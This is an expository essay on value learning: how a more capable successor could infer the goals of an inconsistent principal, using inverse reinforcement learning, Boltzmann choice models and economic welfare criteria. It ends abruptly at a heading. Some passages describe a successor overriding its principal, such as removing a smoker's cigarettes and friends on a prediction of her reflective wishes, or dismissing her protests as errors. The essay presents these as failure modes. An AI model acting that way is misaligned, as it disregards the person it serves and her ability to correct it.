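# Learning the Goals of an Inconsistent and Error-Prone Principal

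## A capable agent that must serve the goals of a confused one

Value learning is the task of inferring what an agent values from evidence, such as its choices and statements, instead of writing down its goals in advance. AI researchers took it up because they expect machines to act for people with less and less supervision, and because nobody knows how to write a complete list of what people want. The task is hardest when the learner is much more capable than the agent it must serve, and can see that the agent contradicts itself and makes mistakes.

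Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat that case as a principal–agent problem, the economic term for one party acting on another's behalf. They had published the argument a year earlier in *Robust Delegation*, a web essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An initial agent, the principal, wants help with its goals and builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The principal decides exactly what the successor will be like, so in one sense it has all the power, but in another sense the much more intelligent successor does. The principal's problem is how to trust the successor. Value learning concerns the successor's problem, which is how to respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology", where an ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to model the world.

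The principal can be a human, an AI system that builds a more intelligent one, or an agent that wants to rely on its future self. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the last two cases, because for an agent that is part of the world, its future self is another part of the environment. They also give the succession of kings as an example without AI. A woman of forty who tries to keep the promises she made at twenty is a successor too, and her past self is the principal.

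A malicious successor is an obvious danger, but even one that wants only to help needs to know what would help. The principal may not understand its own goals, and cannot specify this in exact detail. The principal also cannot simply approve each step, because the point of delegating is that the successor learns things and uses skills that the principal lacks.

### Helping a toddler

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the successor's position with an assistance game. In this kind of game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine share one measure of success that only the human knows. The machine tries to help while it works out what the human wants. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an adult takes the machine's place and a toddler takes the human's.

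The toddler may be too irrational to count as optimizing anything. He demands the red cup, throws it on the floor when it comes, and then cries for it. An adult looking for his goal may find none, or may find one only by deciding which half of this behavior to treat as error.

The toddler may also be optimizing something in an ontology that makes no sense. He wants the moon to stop following the car. The wish is sincere and quite definite, but the adult, who knows better what the moon does, cannot find the thing in her own picture of the world that would grant it. (A successor whose picture of the world keeps improving meets this repeatedly.)

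A toddler's answers also depend on how the adult phrases her questions. The toddler says no to "Do you want to leave the playground?" but yes to "Shall we go home and see the dog?", though both mean leaving. With the right series of questions, the adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Even an honest adult has this problem, because she has to phrase the question somehow and any phrasing may influence the answer.

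An ordinary employer can correct an assistant who has misunderstood, but the toddler is badly placed to do that. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the helper has to be "bigger" in some sense to be more capable, which seems to imply that the one it helps cannot supervise it very well. None of this depends on age, and a committee of professors might look much the same to a sufficiently capable successor.

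### Where the problem came from

The *value learning* entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this work first circulated, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". Dewey argued against simply training a machine to maximize a reward signal, because the signal can differ from what the designers value. He proposed a machine that keeps a pool of possible utility functions, which score whole outcomes, and weights each one by its probability given the history of the machine's interactions. The machine then chooses the action with the highest weighted score. Updating the weights requires an estimate of how likely the principal would have been to behave as it did if a given utility function were the right one. The scheme does not specify this link between values and behaviour, and most of the difficulties in the subject come from trying to specify it.

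In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) set out the task for machines far more intelligent than their operators. His opening example is a system with the goal of curing cancer, which, as stated, does not rule out kidnapping people for experiments. He observes that engineers train systems to recognise cats in videos even though nobody can write a formal rule for doing so. Perhaps they could train a system to recognise valuable outcomes, which also lack a formal rule, in a similarly indirect way.

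Soares also warns that understanding an intention does not produce a motive to carry it out. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. So a successor clever enough to work out the principal's goals must also be designed to pursue them. He adds that human preferences are often contradictory, and that operators with ambitious goals may not know what they intend.

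### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In the standard technical setting, the world is in some state at each moment, and the agent picks an action, which leads with certain probabilities to a next state. A reward function gives each state or action a number that measures how good it is for the agent. The agent cares about the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy.

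Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the modern version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from optimal behaviour, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's decisions.

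Inferring an agent's reward function is useful even when its policy can be observed. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A British driver's habits would be dangerous in France, but the aim of arriving quickly without hitting anybody would still apply there. More generally, Cao and colleagues argue that only the reward lets an observer predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

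Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent acts optimally. A reward function then fits the behaviour if no change of action, in any state, would have brought the agent more. People do not act optimally, so most later work replaces perfect choice with noisy choice. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, also called softmax. An agent that chooses among options with utilities $U(a)$ picks option $a$ with probability

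$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options $b$. When choices have lasting consequences, $U(a)$ stands for the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks what is better for it. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it approaches perfection. Good options win more often than bad ones, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

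Two respectable arguments support this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) finds that the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing about a person's choices except that she settles for results within some margin of the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's utility with random error that follows a particular distribution. The same survey notes that with two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Developers of language models use this model to fit a reward function to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it remains the standard model for that purpose, and the usual practice is to treat $\beta$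 as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

Extensions of the formula also cover a principal that is still forming its views. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lets the principal choose by its current estimate of its own reward function, and assumes that this estimate approaches the true one over time. This assumption would suit a toddler who is finding out which foods he likes, but not one whose errors never fade.

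### The smoker

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They argue that a model might predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

An observer watches a smoker on ten occasions when she has a cigarette within reach. She lights up on eight of them and abstains on two. She also says that she wants to quit. The observer uses the Boltzmann model with two options, and sets $\beta$ to 1 as a choice of units. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the utilities:

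$$\frac{P(\text{smoke})}{P(\text{abstain})} = e^{U(\text{smoke}) - U(\text{abstain})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

The difference is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of smoking. It would be 0.69 with $\beta = 2$ and 2.77 with $\beta = 0.5$, but the sign is the same for any positive $\beta$, so the naive inference is that she prefers to smoke.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. After ten occasions, the estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so a cautious observer would still hesitate. If the smoker keeps smoking at the same rate for a thousand occasions, the standard error falls to about 0.08, and the observer becomes nearly certain of a conclusion that she rejects.

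The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, which it defines as choices of the option with the lower utility. Here those are the two evenings on which she abstained. A successor that accepted the inferred utilities and acted on them without noise would make sure she smoked ten times out of ten. But the formula allows only for random mistakes, whereas human departures from optimal choice are systematic, as Evans and colleagues stress. If a bias keeps someone from choosing what she prefers, a learner that treats all mistakes as random concludes that she did not prefer it.

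The answer also depends on how the observer counts the options. *LESS is More* (2020) gives an example with one path to the left and one equally good path to the right, where the Boltzmann model puts the chance of going left at one half. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers that chance to a quarter. Similarly, suppose the smoker has four brands in the drawer, likes them equally, and the observer lists each as a separate option. If all four brands had the same utility as abstaining, the model would already predict smoking 80% of the time, so the inferred preference for a cigarette over none drops from 1.39 to zero. With a fifth brand it turns negative, but this apparent wish to quit comes only from the number of brands listed, so it is no reason to trust the method.

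### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even a principal with no biases leaves the learner with some ambiguity about its goals, but a principal's mistakes create a deeper kind.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify this ambiguity by its cause for agents that act optimally. A reward function that gives every state the same number fits any behaviour, because an agent with that function has no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what the agent does in any environment. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 describe the same incentives in different units. This sort of ambiguity is harmless for most purposes.

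A more troublesome ambiguity arises when two different sets of incentives produce the same optimal policy in the observed environment. Amin and Singh draw a small maze in which an agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. The agent might value only x, or it might also value a square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The observed routes fit both accounts, but the observer can learn more by moving the walls. In a second maze, the agent's behaviour shows that it values y. In a third, it goes to y when reaching x would take 11 steps or more and y is at most 4 steps away, which indicates how much it values y relative to x.

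Amin and Singh give a procedure for an experimenter who can arrange the environment at will. It first finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also tested a case where the observer can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error above 5 on the square whose value it estimated least accurately.

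Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that choose by the Boltzmann formula. Even a learner who knows the policy perfectly in one environment can assign any long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward function fits each such assignment. With $n$ states, $n$ numbers remain free, because the policy does not separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later.

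For the smoker, the 1.39 is the sum of the cigarette's immediate value to her and its effect on her future. It might be 1.39 of pleasure with no thought of consequences, or –1 for a cigarette she does not enjoy plus 2.39 for escaping withdrawal. Suppose the observer finds a setting in which smoking one cigarette does not change her future, and there she smokes 95 times in 100. The difference in that setting is ln 19, about 2.94, and all of it is immediate. In the original setting, then, the future must count for about –1.56. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually fixes the reward up to an added constant. They caution that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

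The learner may not need to remove every ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if all the remaining candidate reward functions lead to the same policy for the intended use, it does not matter which one is true. This is reassuring for a robot that will work where its teacher worked, but less so for a successor whose greater abilities will take it into situations where the candidates may lead to different policies.

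All these remedies assume that the observer already knows the planner. They treat the agent as either optimal or Boltzmann-noisy with a known $\beta$. Watching the smoker at home, in a bar and after a rise in the price of tobacco would separate her pleasures from her concern for the future only if her choices weigh the two as she would want. If they do not, new environments supply more choices with the same fault, and the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which choices are faults.

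### Why a perfect copy falls short

For many jobs, it is sensible for the successor to imitate the principal instead of trying to learn its goals. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. If the expert drives well, a successor that drives about as well is good enough.

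When a principal makes systematic mistakes, an agent that imitates the principal more accurately also repeats those mistakes more accurately. A perfect model of the smoker smokes on eight occasions out of ten, reproducing her relapses along with the rest of her conduct, and a perfect model of the toddler throws the cup. Imitation also prevents the principal from benefiting from the successor's greater ability, since the successor would have to stop imitating in order to do better.

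To do better, the successor has to depart from what the principal does, and it needs a model of the principal's mistakes to determine where. This model determines which behaviour the successor should discard as error and which it should keep as evidence of a goal. Accurate prediction, the usual test of a learned model, doesn't help in choosing this one, because models that imply different goals can predict the same behaviour. Suppose the principal smokes on eight evenings out of ten. She might like smoking and slip on the other two evenings, or she might want to stop and fail on those eight. A successor using the first explanation would supply her with cigarettes, while one using the second would hide her lighter.

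### The order of work

The smoker's conduct and words disagree, so someone must decide what would count as her values before anyone can infer them. Until that is settled, it isn't clear what her behaviour leaves open, or why no amount of it separates her goals from her mistakes. A designer can respond by building an explicit model of the mistakes, using human judgement for the assumptions that observation does not supply. Since the model will be wrong somewhere, the designer must then find out how much a given error distorts the inferred values. Values that pass this test are still in the principal's terms, and the successor must translate them into its own better picture of the world. It must also avoid changing the principal while learning about her. Because it will have to act long before the learning is complete, it needs a rule for acting while still unsure what she wants.

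## Deciding what counts as the values of an inconsistent principal

A successor has to book an activity for its principal on Saturday. The options are a hike (A), lunch with friends (B), a day at home with a book (C) and a sales talk about timeshare apartments (D). It asks her to rank them three times on Friday, and she gives a different ranking each time.

| Time of asking | Ranking, best first |
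|---|---|
| Morning | A, B, C, D |
| Noon | B, C, A, D |
| Evening | C, A, B, D |

The options stay the same all day, and she learns nothing new about them. The successor could watch her for a thousand Fridays and learn to predict every answer, but those predictions would not determine what it should book.

A system that learns a principal's values needs a definition of what it is trying to learn. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, wrote that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory rule for deriving what people ideally value from a description of the world that includes them. He conceded that such a rule might be short, since the complicated part could stay in the brains it reads. But short rules that work on a small scale can fail on a large one. His example is a rule that something good has happened whenever people smile. The proposals below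 are more careful than that, and they treat the Saturday principal and the smoker differently.

### What the principal chooses now

The successor could do whatever the principal picks at the moment of acting. It would then book the hike if bookings close in the morning and the lunch if they close at noon, and it would hand the smoker a cigarette eight times out of ten.

Taking the principal's choices themselves as the target requires no theory of mistakes and never overrules the principal. Most adults expect shops to treat their choices this way. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes an interpretation of economics in which choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal a deeper objective.

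The trouble is that somebody has to choose when and how to ask. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in which cafeteria customers take more of whatever is displayed prominently. The director cannot simply give them what they would choose on their own, because the food has to go somewhere and its position affects what they choose. A successor that decides when to ask about Saturday is in the same position as the director, and it is probably much better at predicting the effect. If it asks every week at nine in the morning, the principal will go on many hikes, and the successor will look perfectly obedient even if this target has failed.

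### Choices with the mistakes removed

A more ambitious successor would work out what the principal would choose if she made no mistakes. Economists call this preference purification. Sunstein and Thaler describe the standard as the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

In some cases this is plainly right. Infante and colleagues, who criticize the approach, mention energy markets in which several suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. A successor that moved its principal to the cheapest tariff would depart from her choice but give her what she wanted.

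Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker worked out a quantitative form of the method for a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict each other. The physician fits a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives losses extra weight, then resets those two biases to neutral values and bases the decision on what remains. The question here is whether the correction always leaves something definite, which is separate from whether one can build such a model correctly.

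Infante and colleagues recall an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median value was $7.12 among students who had received the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among those who chose between a mug and money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational, but one cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

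The same thing happens with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In the first, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, holds that a person should choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted utility. Let nothing be worth 0 to her, $2,500,000 be worth 1, and $500,000 be worth $u$. Taking the certain money means that

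$$u > 0.1 + 0.89u, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11u > 0.1.$$

Taking the larger prize in the second choice means that $0.11u < 0.1$, which is inconsistent with her first choice. A successor can make her consistent by setting $u$ above 0.909, which makes her cautious in both choices, or below it, which makes her bold in both. The theory requires one of these repairs but gives no reason to prefer either.

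### Whether a rational chooser lies underneath

Infante and colleagues argue that purification implicitly assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its actions. They test this assumption with an imagined character named SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. He is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would be independent of where the cake is.

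Correcting a principal's reasoning errors may not make her preferences consistent. Joe's reaching for the cake did not result from a reasoning error, so a better reasoner would have nothing to correct. Infante and colleagues conclude that attributing such choices to errors of reasoning is a misconception. If they are right, removing every error from the Saturday principal might leave her just as fond of hiking in the morning and reading in the evening.

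The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they criticise, thinks of a preference as a kind of judgement. In his view, people prefer one thing to another when they rank it higher after considering everything they think relevant. These judgements can be mistaken, and Hausman lists inertia, inattention and addiction among the flaws that make people's preferences a poor guide to their welfare. He published a comment on their paper, and they replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016).

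Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, gives a different reply. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and argues that a structural standard can explain purified preferences without an inner agent who holds them. The purified ranking would apply to the smoker as a standard, the way a grammatical rule applies to a speaker who has never heard of it.

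In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts a reply of this kind and even grants that expected utility theory is the correct account of rationality. She takes purified preferences to be the ones a person ought to have, given their existing desires and commitments. She objects that those desires may be too vague to settle which consistent preferences the person ought to have.

One of her examples is somebody looking for a flat who cares about size, commute and nature. The first flat is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. The second is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature. The third is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. The flat hunter compares them in pairs and prefers whichever is better on more of the three criteria. The second flat beats the first on size and commute, the third beats the second on size and nature, and the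 first beats the third on commute and nature. These preferences form a cycle, even though the flat hunter was not tired, inattentive or misled by a salesman.

To be consistent, the flat hunter must give up one of these three preferences, but consistency does not determine which one, and perhaps nothing about her does either. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that someone's welfare is already precise from the fact that she ought to have precise preferences. Until the flat hunter decides how to trade space against travel, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her.

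This objection to purification should worry a designer most, because it concedes so much. Better psychology would not help, since the principal herself has no single ranking of her options for Saturday. A purifying successor would have to pick one of her three rankings, and the choice would be its own. If it picked the morning ranking and treated the other two as errors, it would also treat her protest at noon that she wants to see her friends as an error. Purification still works well for electricity bills, where everyone agrees on what would be better.

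### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal avoids guessing by keeping only the comparisons on which the principal's choices never conflict. It appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* the year after the working paper.

They describe a choice situation by a menu $X$ of options and a frame $d$, which they call an ancillary condition. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an observer does not count when judging the result, such as the time of asking or the option that happens to be the default. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options the principal is willing to choose from menu $X$ in frame $d$, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of situations that the observer takes as guidance. Then $x$ ranks above $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, under this condition:

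$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in\mathcal{G}\ \text{ with } x,y\in X.$$

In words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have had $x$.

In the Saturday example, suppose she always takes the highest-ranked option on offer. Neither the hike nor the lunch ranks above the other, because when both are available she chooses the hike in the morning and the lunch at noon. The other pairs among A, B and C are unranked for the same reason. She never chooses D, the timeshare talk, when any of the others is available, so A, B and C each rank above D. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when every menu can occur in every frame and each frame has its own consistent ranking, as here, $P^*$ amounts to unanimity among the person's different selves.

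A majority vote among the morning, noon and evening selves would be more decisive, but the resulting preferences form a cycle. The hike beats the lunch by two to one, with the noon self against. The lunch beats the book by two to one, with the evening self against. The book beats the hike by two to one, with the morning self against. A successor that followed the majority could move her booking from the book to the lunch, then to the hike, then back to the book. Each change would have majority support, and she would pay three rebooking fees to end up with her original booking.

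$P^*$ cannot contain a cycle like this. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the principal were offered all three together. She could not choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available, so she would have nothing left to choose. Since she does choose something, the three rankings cannot all hold. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles.

The argument depends on what she would choose from the whole menu. If the flat hunter has only ever seen flats in pairs, $P^*$ calculated from those pairs has a cycle. Now suppose she sees all three together and takes the small one. She has then chosen the small flat with the medium one available, so the medium flat no longer ranks above the small one, and the cycle is broken.

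Bernheim and Rangel also show that no criterion can rank more pairs than $P^*$ without overruling a choice. A designer who wants to rank more pairs must therefore treat at least one of the principal's choices as a mistake.

Given this target, the successor would cancel the timeshare talk and treat the other three as open. It would neither buy the smoker's cigarettes nor hide her lighter, because she sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains when she could do either. It could still find her the same brand at a lower price, assuming she never knowingly pays more.

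This restraint can leave the principal without help when she might most want it. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful", and it does give the least guidance where she is most conflicted. When it fails, the successor does nothing while the smoker gets ill.

The criterion is also fragile, because adding a frame to $\mathcal{G}$ can remove rankings but never create them. Suppose that one Friday at midnight, after an hour with a gifted salesman, the principal chooses the timeshare talk over each of the other three. All her rankings then disappear. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice might become nearly useless as a guide if every conceivable situation is included, and they allow the observer to discard situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. If others can lead the principal to say almost anything, the observer will have to discard many situations, and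 deciding which ones to discard means deciding where she makes mistakes. This still requires less than purification, because the successor has to judge that her choice after the hour with the salesman does not count, but does not have to work out what she would have chosen without him.

Even telling a frame from an option takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would keep its meaning if somebody else made the choice. A car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. When a person chooses is tied to that person, so it belongs to the frame. They count hunger as neither, because it is a condition that affects how good the food will be for the person choosing.

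Suppose the smoker decides in the morning not to smoke that night, but then does. One might trust the morning decision because she makes it away from temptation, or the evening one because she properly feels what a cigarette is worth to her only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that one cannot tell from the pattern of choices which decision to trust, so they keep both and accept the ambiguity.

Thoma says their approach avoids the precision fallacy because it allows a person's welfare to be indeterminate. This should appeal to a designer who doubts that there is always a best Saturday.

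### One utility function from many partial preferences

A successor that must act will often need more than a list of things to avoid. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 that it should combine the principal's conflicting preferences into a single utility function, though he did not think people already have one. He wanted a utility function because an agent that rewrites itself is less likely to change it by accident, and because it carries over more easily to new situations.

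He starts from what he calls partial preferences. Each exists in a person's mental model of the world and compares two situations in one respect while holding the rest fixed, such as being rich instead of poor. The successor looks for these in how the person thinks, and would draw many of them out with short hypothetical questions. Long questions are risky because a skilled questioner can use them to create preferences that the person didn't have before.

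Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. The successor groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up by weight. It then applies her meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. For example, a wish to be more generous raises the weight of her generous preferences.

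In the Saturday example, each self's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last 0. The hike, the lunch and the book then have 6 points each, and the timeshare talk has none. If the morning self counts for 10% more, perhaps because the principal says she thinks most clearly then, the hike has 6.3 points, the lunch 6.2 and the book 6.1. The successor now has a complete ranking and books the hike, but only because of her remark about mornings.

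Suppose that the pleasure of a cigarette has weight 3 for the smoker, her dislike of the smell 1 and her fear of illness 1.5. The total then favours smoking by 0.5. She also wishes that her cravings had less influence over her, so the successor might reduce the weight of the pleasure. After a 10% reduction, the total still favours smoking by 0.2, but after a 20% reduction it favours abstaining by 0.1.

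Of the targets so far, only this one specifies how to count her statement that she wants to quit. It also gives some protection against absurd results. A successor that noticed people's dislike of painful conversations might decide to abolish conversation, but almost everyone also strongly prefers not to be totally alone, and that preference is included in the same sum. Armstrong argues that, for this reason, even an approximate version that got many details wrong would avoid most disasters.

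The protection does not cover a principal whose preferences are nearly balanced, because the verdict then depends on weights and scales that the designer has to choose. Armstrong says that one constructs the function rather than finding it, and he hopes that the different ways of constructing it will differ little where it matters. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said that one could start with low-level values and fit them to the meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and fit the rest to them, and that nobody really knows which is better. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

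Thoma's objection applies here too. The synthesis yields one precise ranking that the principal could adopt, but there is a danger in telling her that it was hers all along. Armstrong expects this to cause trouble because people tend to reject values imposed on them. If a machine tells its principal what she really prefers, she will probably disagree.

Adding up points also treats options with equal scores as equally good, which may misdescribe her preferences. If the hike and the lunch were equally good for her, packing better sandwiches would make the hike the right choice. But at noon she would still rather see her friends, however good the sandwiches are. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Choosing the weights more carefully won't make such options equally good for her.

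### What the principal would want on reflection

Another approach is to use the values the principal would settle on if she resolved the conflict herself under better conditions. In 2004 Yudkowsky called a target of this kind coherent extrapolated volition. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He proposed that a machine should act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to a single principal.

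Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, came to a similar idea because he was pessimistic about separating a person's goals from her mistakes, even with unlimited data. He prefers to define her values as whatever she would conclude after a process of deliberation guided by her own policy. That policy covers very long sequences of observations, in which she reads the medical evidence, argues with a friend, writes notes to herself, sleeps and comes back to the question for years. The successor has to predict her conclusion without necessarily putting her through the process.

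This is the most generous of the targets. No outsider has to declare the smoker's cigarettes or her good intentions a mistake, because she would decide that herself. It also leaves room for her to become wiser. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's favourite example of such a change is the move from the American declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. The drafters did not intend this, but he sees it as following fairly directly from what they wrote.

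However, reflection may not lead to a single answer. Suppose the Saturday principal reflects by comparing two options, keeping the one she prefers at most times of day, and then comparing it with the third. By this rule, the hike beats the lunch, the lunch beats the book, and the book beats the hike, so whichever option she considers last wins. If she starts with the hike and the lunch, for example, the hike wins and then loses to the book. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons therefore decides how she spends her Saturday, even though she applies the same rule to every pair.

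The starting point can matter as much. Suppose the smoker finds arguments more convincing when they fit what she already thinks, so that each round of reflection squares her odds that she should quit. If she starts 60% sure that she should quit, her odds are 1.5 to 1. After three rounds they are about 26 to 1, and she is 96% sure. If she starts at 40%, she ends up 96% sure that she should not quit. Real reflection is less mechanical, but people do judge new arguments by their old opinions. Armstrong warns that if someone thinks for a very long time, her views may just drift until they happen to settle somewhere.

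A defender can answer that having several endpoints does little harm if the successor acts only on what they share, as the word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's term suggests. No order of topics leads her to the timeshare talk, so the successor may cancel it. This is a good answer, but it makes the target much more like Bernheim and Rangel's, with orders of argument in place of frames. It also brings back the problem of discarding. Some other sequence of arguments would probably lead her to the talk, so somebody has to decide which sequences count as reflection rather than salesmanship.

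Failure here would be hard to notice. A successor might remove the cigarettes, alcohol and old friends from the smoker's house because it predicts that she would want this after thinking about it for four hundred years. The smoker might be appalled now, and she has no way to check the prediction.

Reflection may also fail to correct a person's faults. The philosopher Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, imagines a narcissist named Adam who always puts himself first. Even with sound logic, correct factual beliefs, coherent attitudes and a rich imagination, Adam may still be a narcissist. Armstrong accepts the same consequence for his synthesis, which would remove a bigot's factual errors but keep any bigotry that did not depend on them.

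### Values that a ranking leaves out

Chang concludes that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Preferences reflect human values only when those values already constrain them, so a designer should start from the values. She objects more generally to replacing a value with something measurable. For example, Amazon wanted an algorithm to find the best job candidates and had it look for people who resembled earlier successful hires, most of whom were men. The algorithm marked down applicants who had captained a women's chess club.

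*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related case against what it calls the preferentist approach. It argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. It also denies that rational agents, human or artificial, must maximise expected utility.

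The smoker example shows why thick content could matter to a successor. A smoker might say that she does not want to be the kind of mother who smells of smoke. A ranking records only that she puts abstaining above smoking. If someone offers her nicotine gum, which has no smell but keeps her addicted, we cannot tell from the ranking whether accepting it fits her values, though her reason would help a lot.

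This does not mean that the successor should drop the principal's preferences and pursue what is truly valuable, which would be a different job. Thoma makes the corresponding point about economics, where an objective standard of welfare could justify precise rankings for people with vague attitudes, but economists would then be measuring something else and deferring less to people's own views. A successor that improved Adam's character against his will might benefit the world, but it would no longer be pursuing Adam's goals. A designer may well want limits on what the successor will do for Adam, and stating them as limits is clearer than presenting them as a discovery about what he wants.

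Chang's proposal for hard choices fits the successor's task more easily. In her account, two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one does not settle the choice, as with the packed lunch. She wants machines to hand such choices to a human, whose answers would do more than report existing values. By committing herself to the hike, the principal would help make herself someone who values hiking. The successor would cancel the timeshare talk without asking and consult her about the rest.

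Her answer will still depend on the time of day. That matters less than it did for the mug or the cafeteria, because if the three Saturdays really are on a par, none of the answers is a mistake. It matters more when one successor asks her every Friday for years, because the hour it picks may gradually determine what sort of person she becomes. And before the successor can hand over only the hard choices, it has to tell them apart from the choices in which she is making an error, though her Friday answers could look the same in both cases.

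## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Christiano asked what a successor with unlimited computing power could conclude about its principal's goals from a table of what she would do after every possible sequence of observations. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the successor must use this table, which is her complete policy, to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He removed the limits on data and computation to make the problem easy, and still thought it wide open.

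The table already contains every prediction, so more accurate prediction cannot help. But the table does not mark which entries are mistakes, and a successor needs to know this to do better than copying her. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair".

He doubted that simple models of error would be enough. They work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled account of what the brain is optimizing might well be "reproductive success", which most people don't want a machine to maximize for them. He thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

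### Three explanations of one smoker

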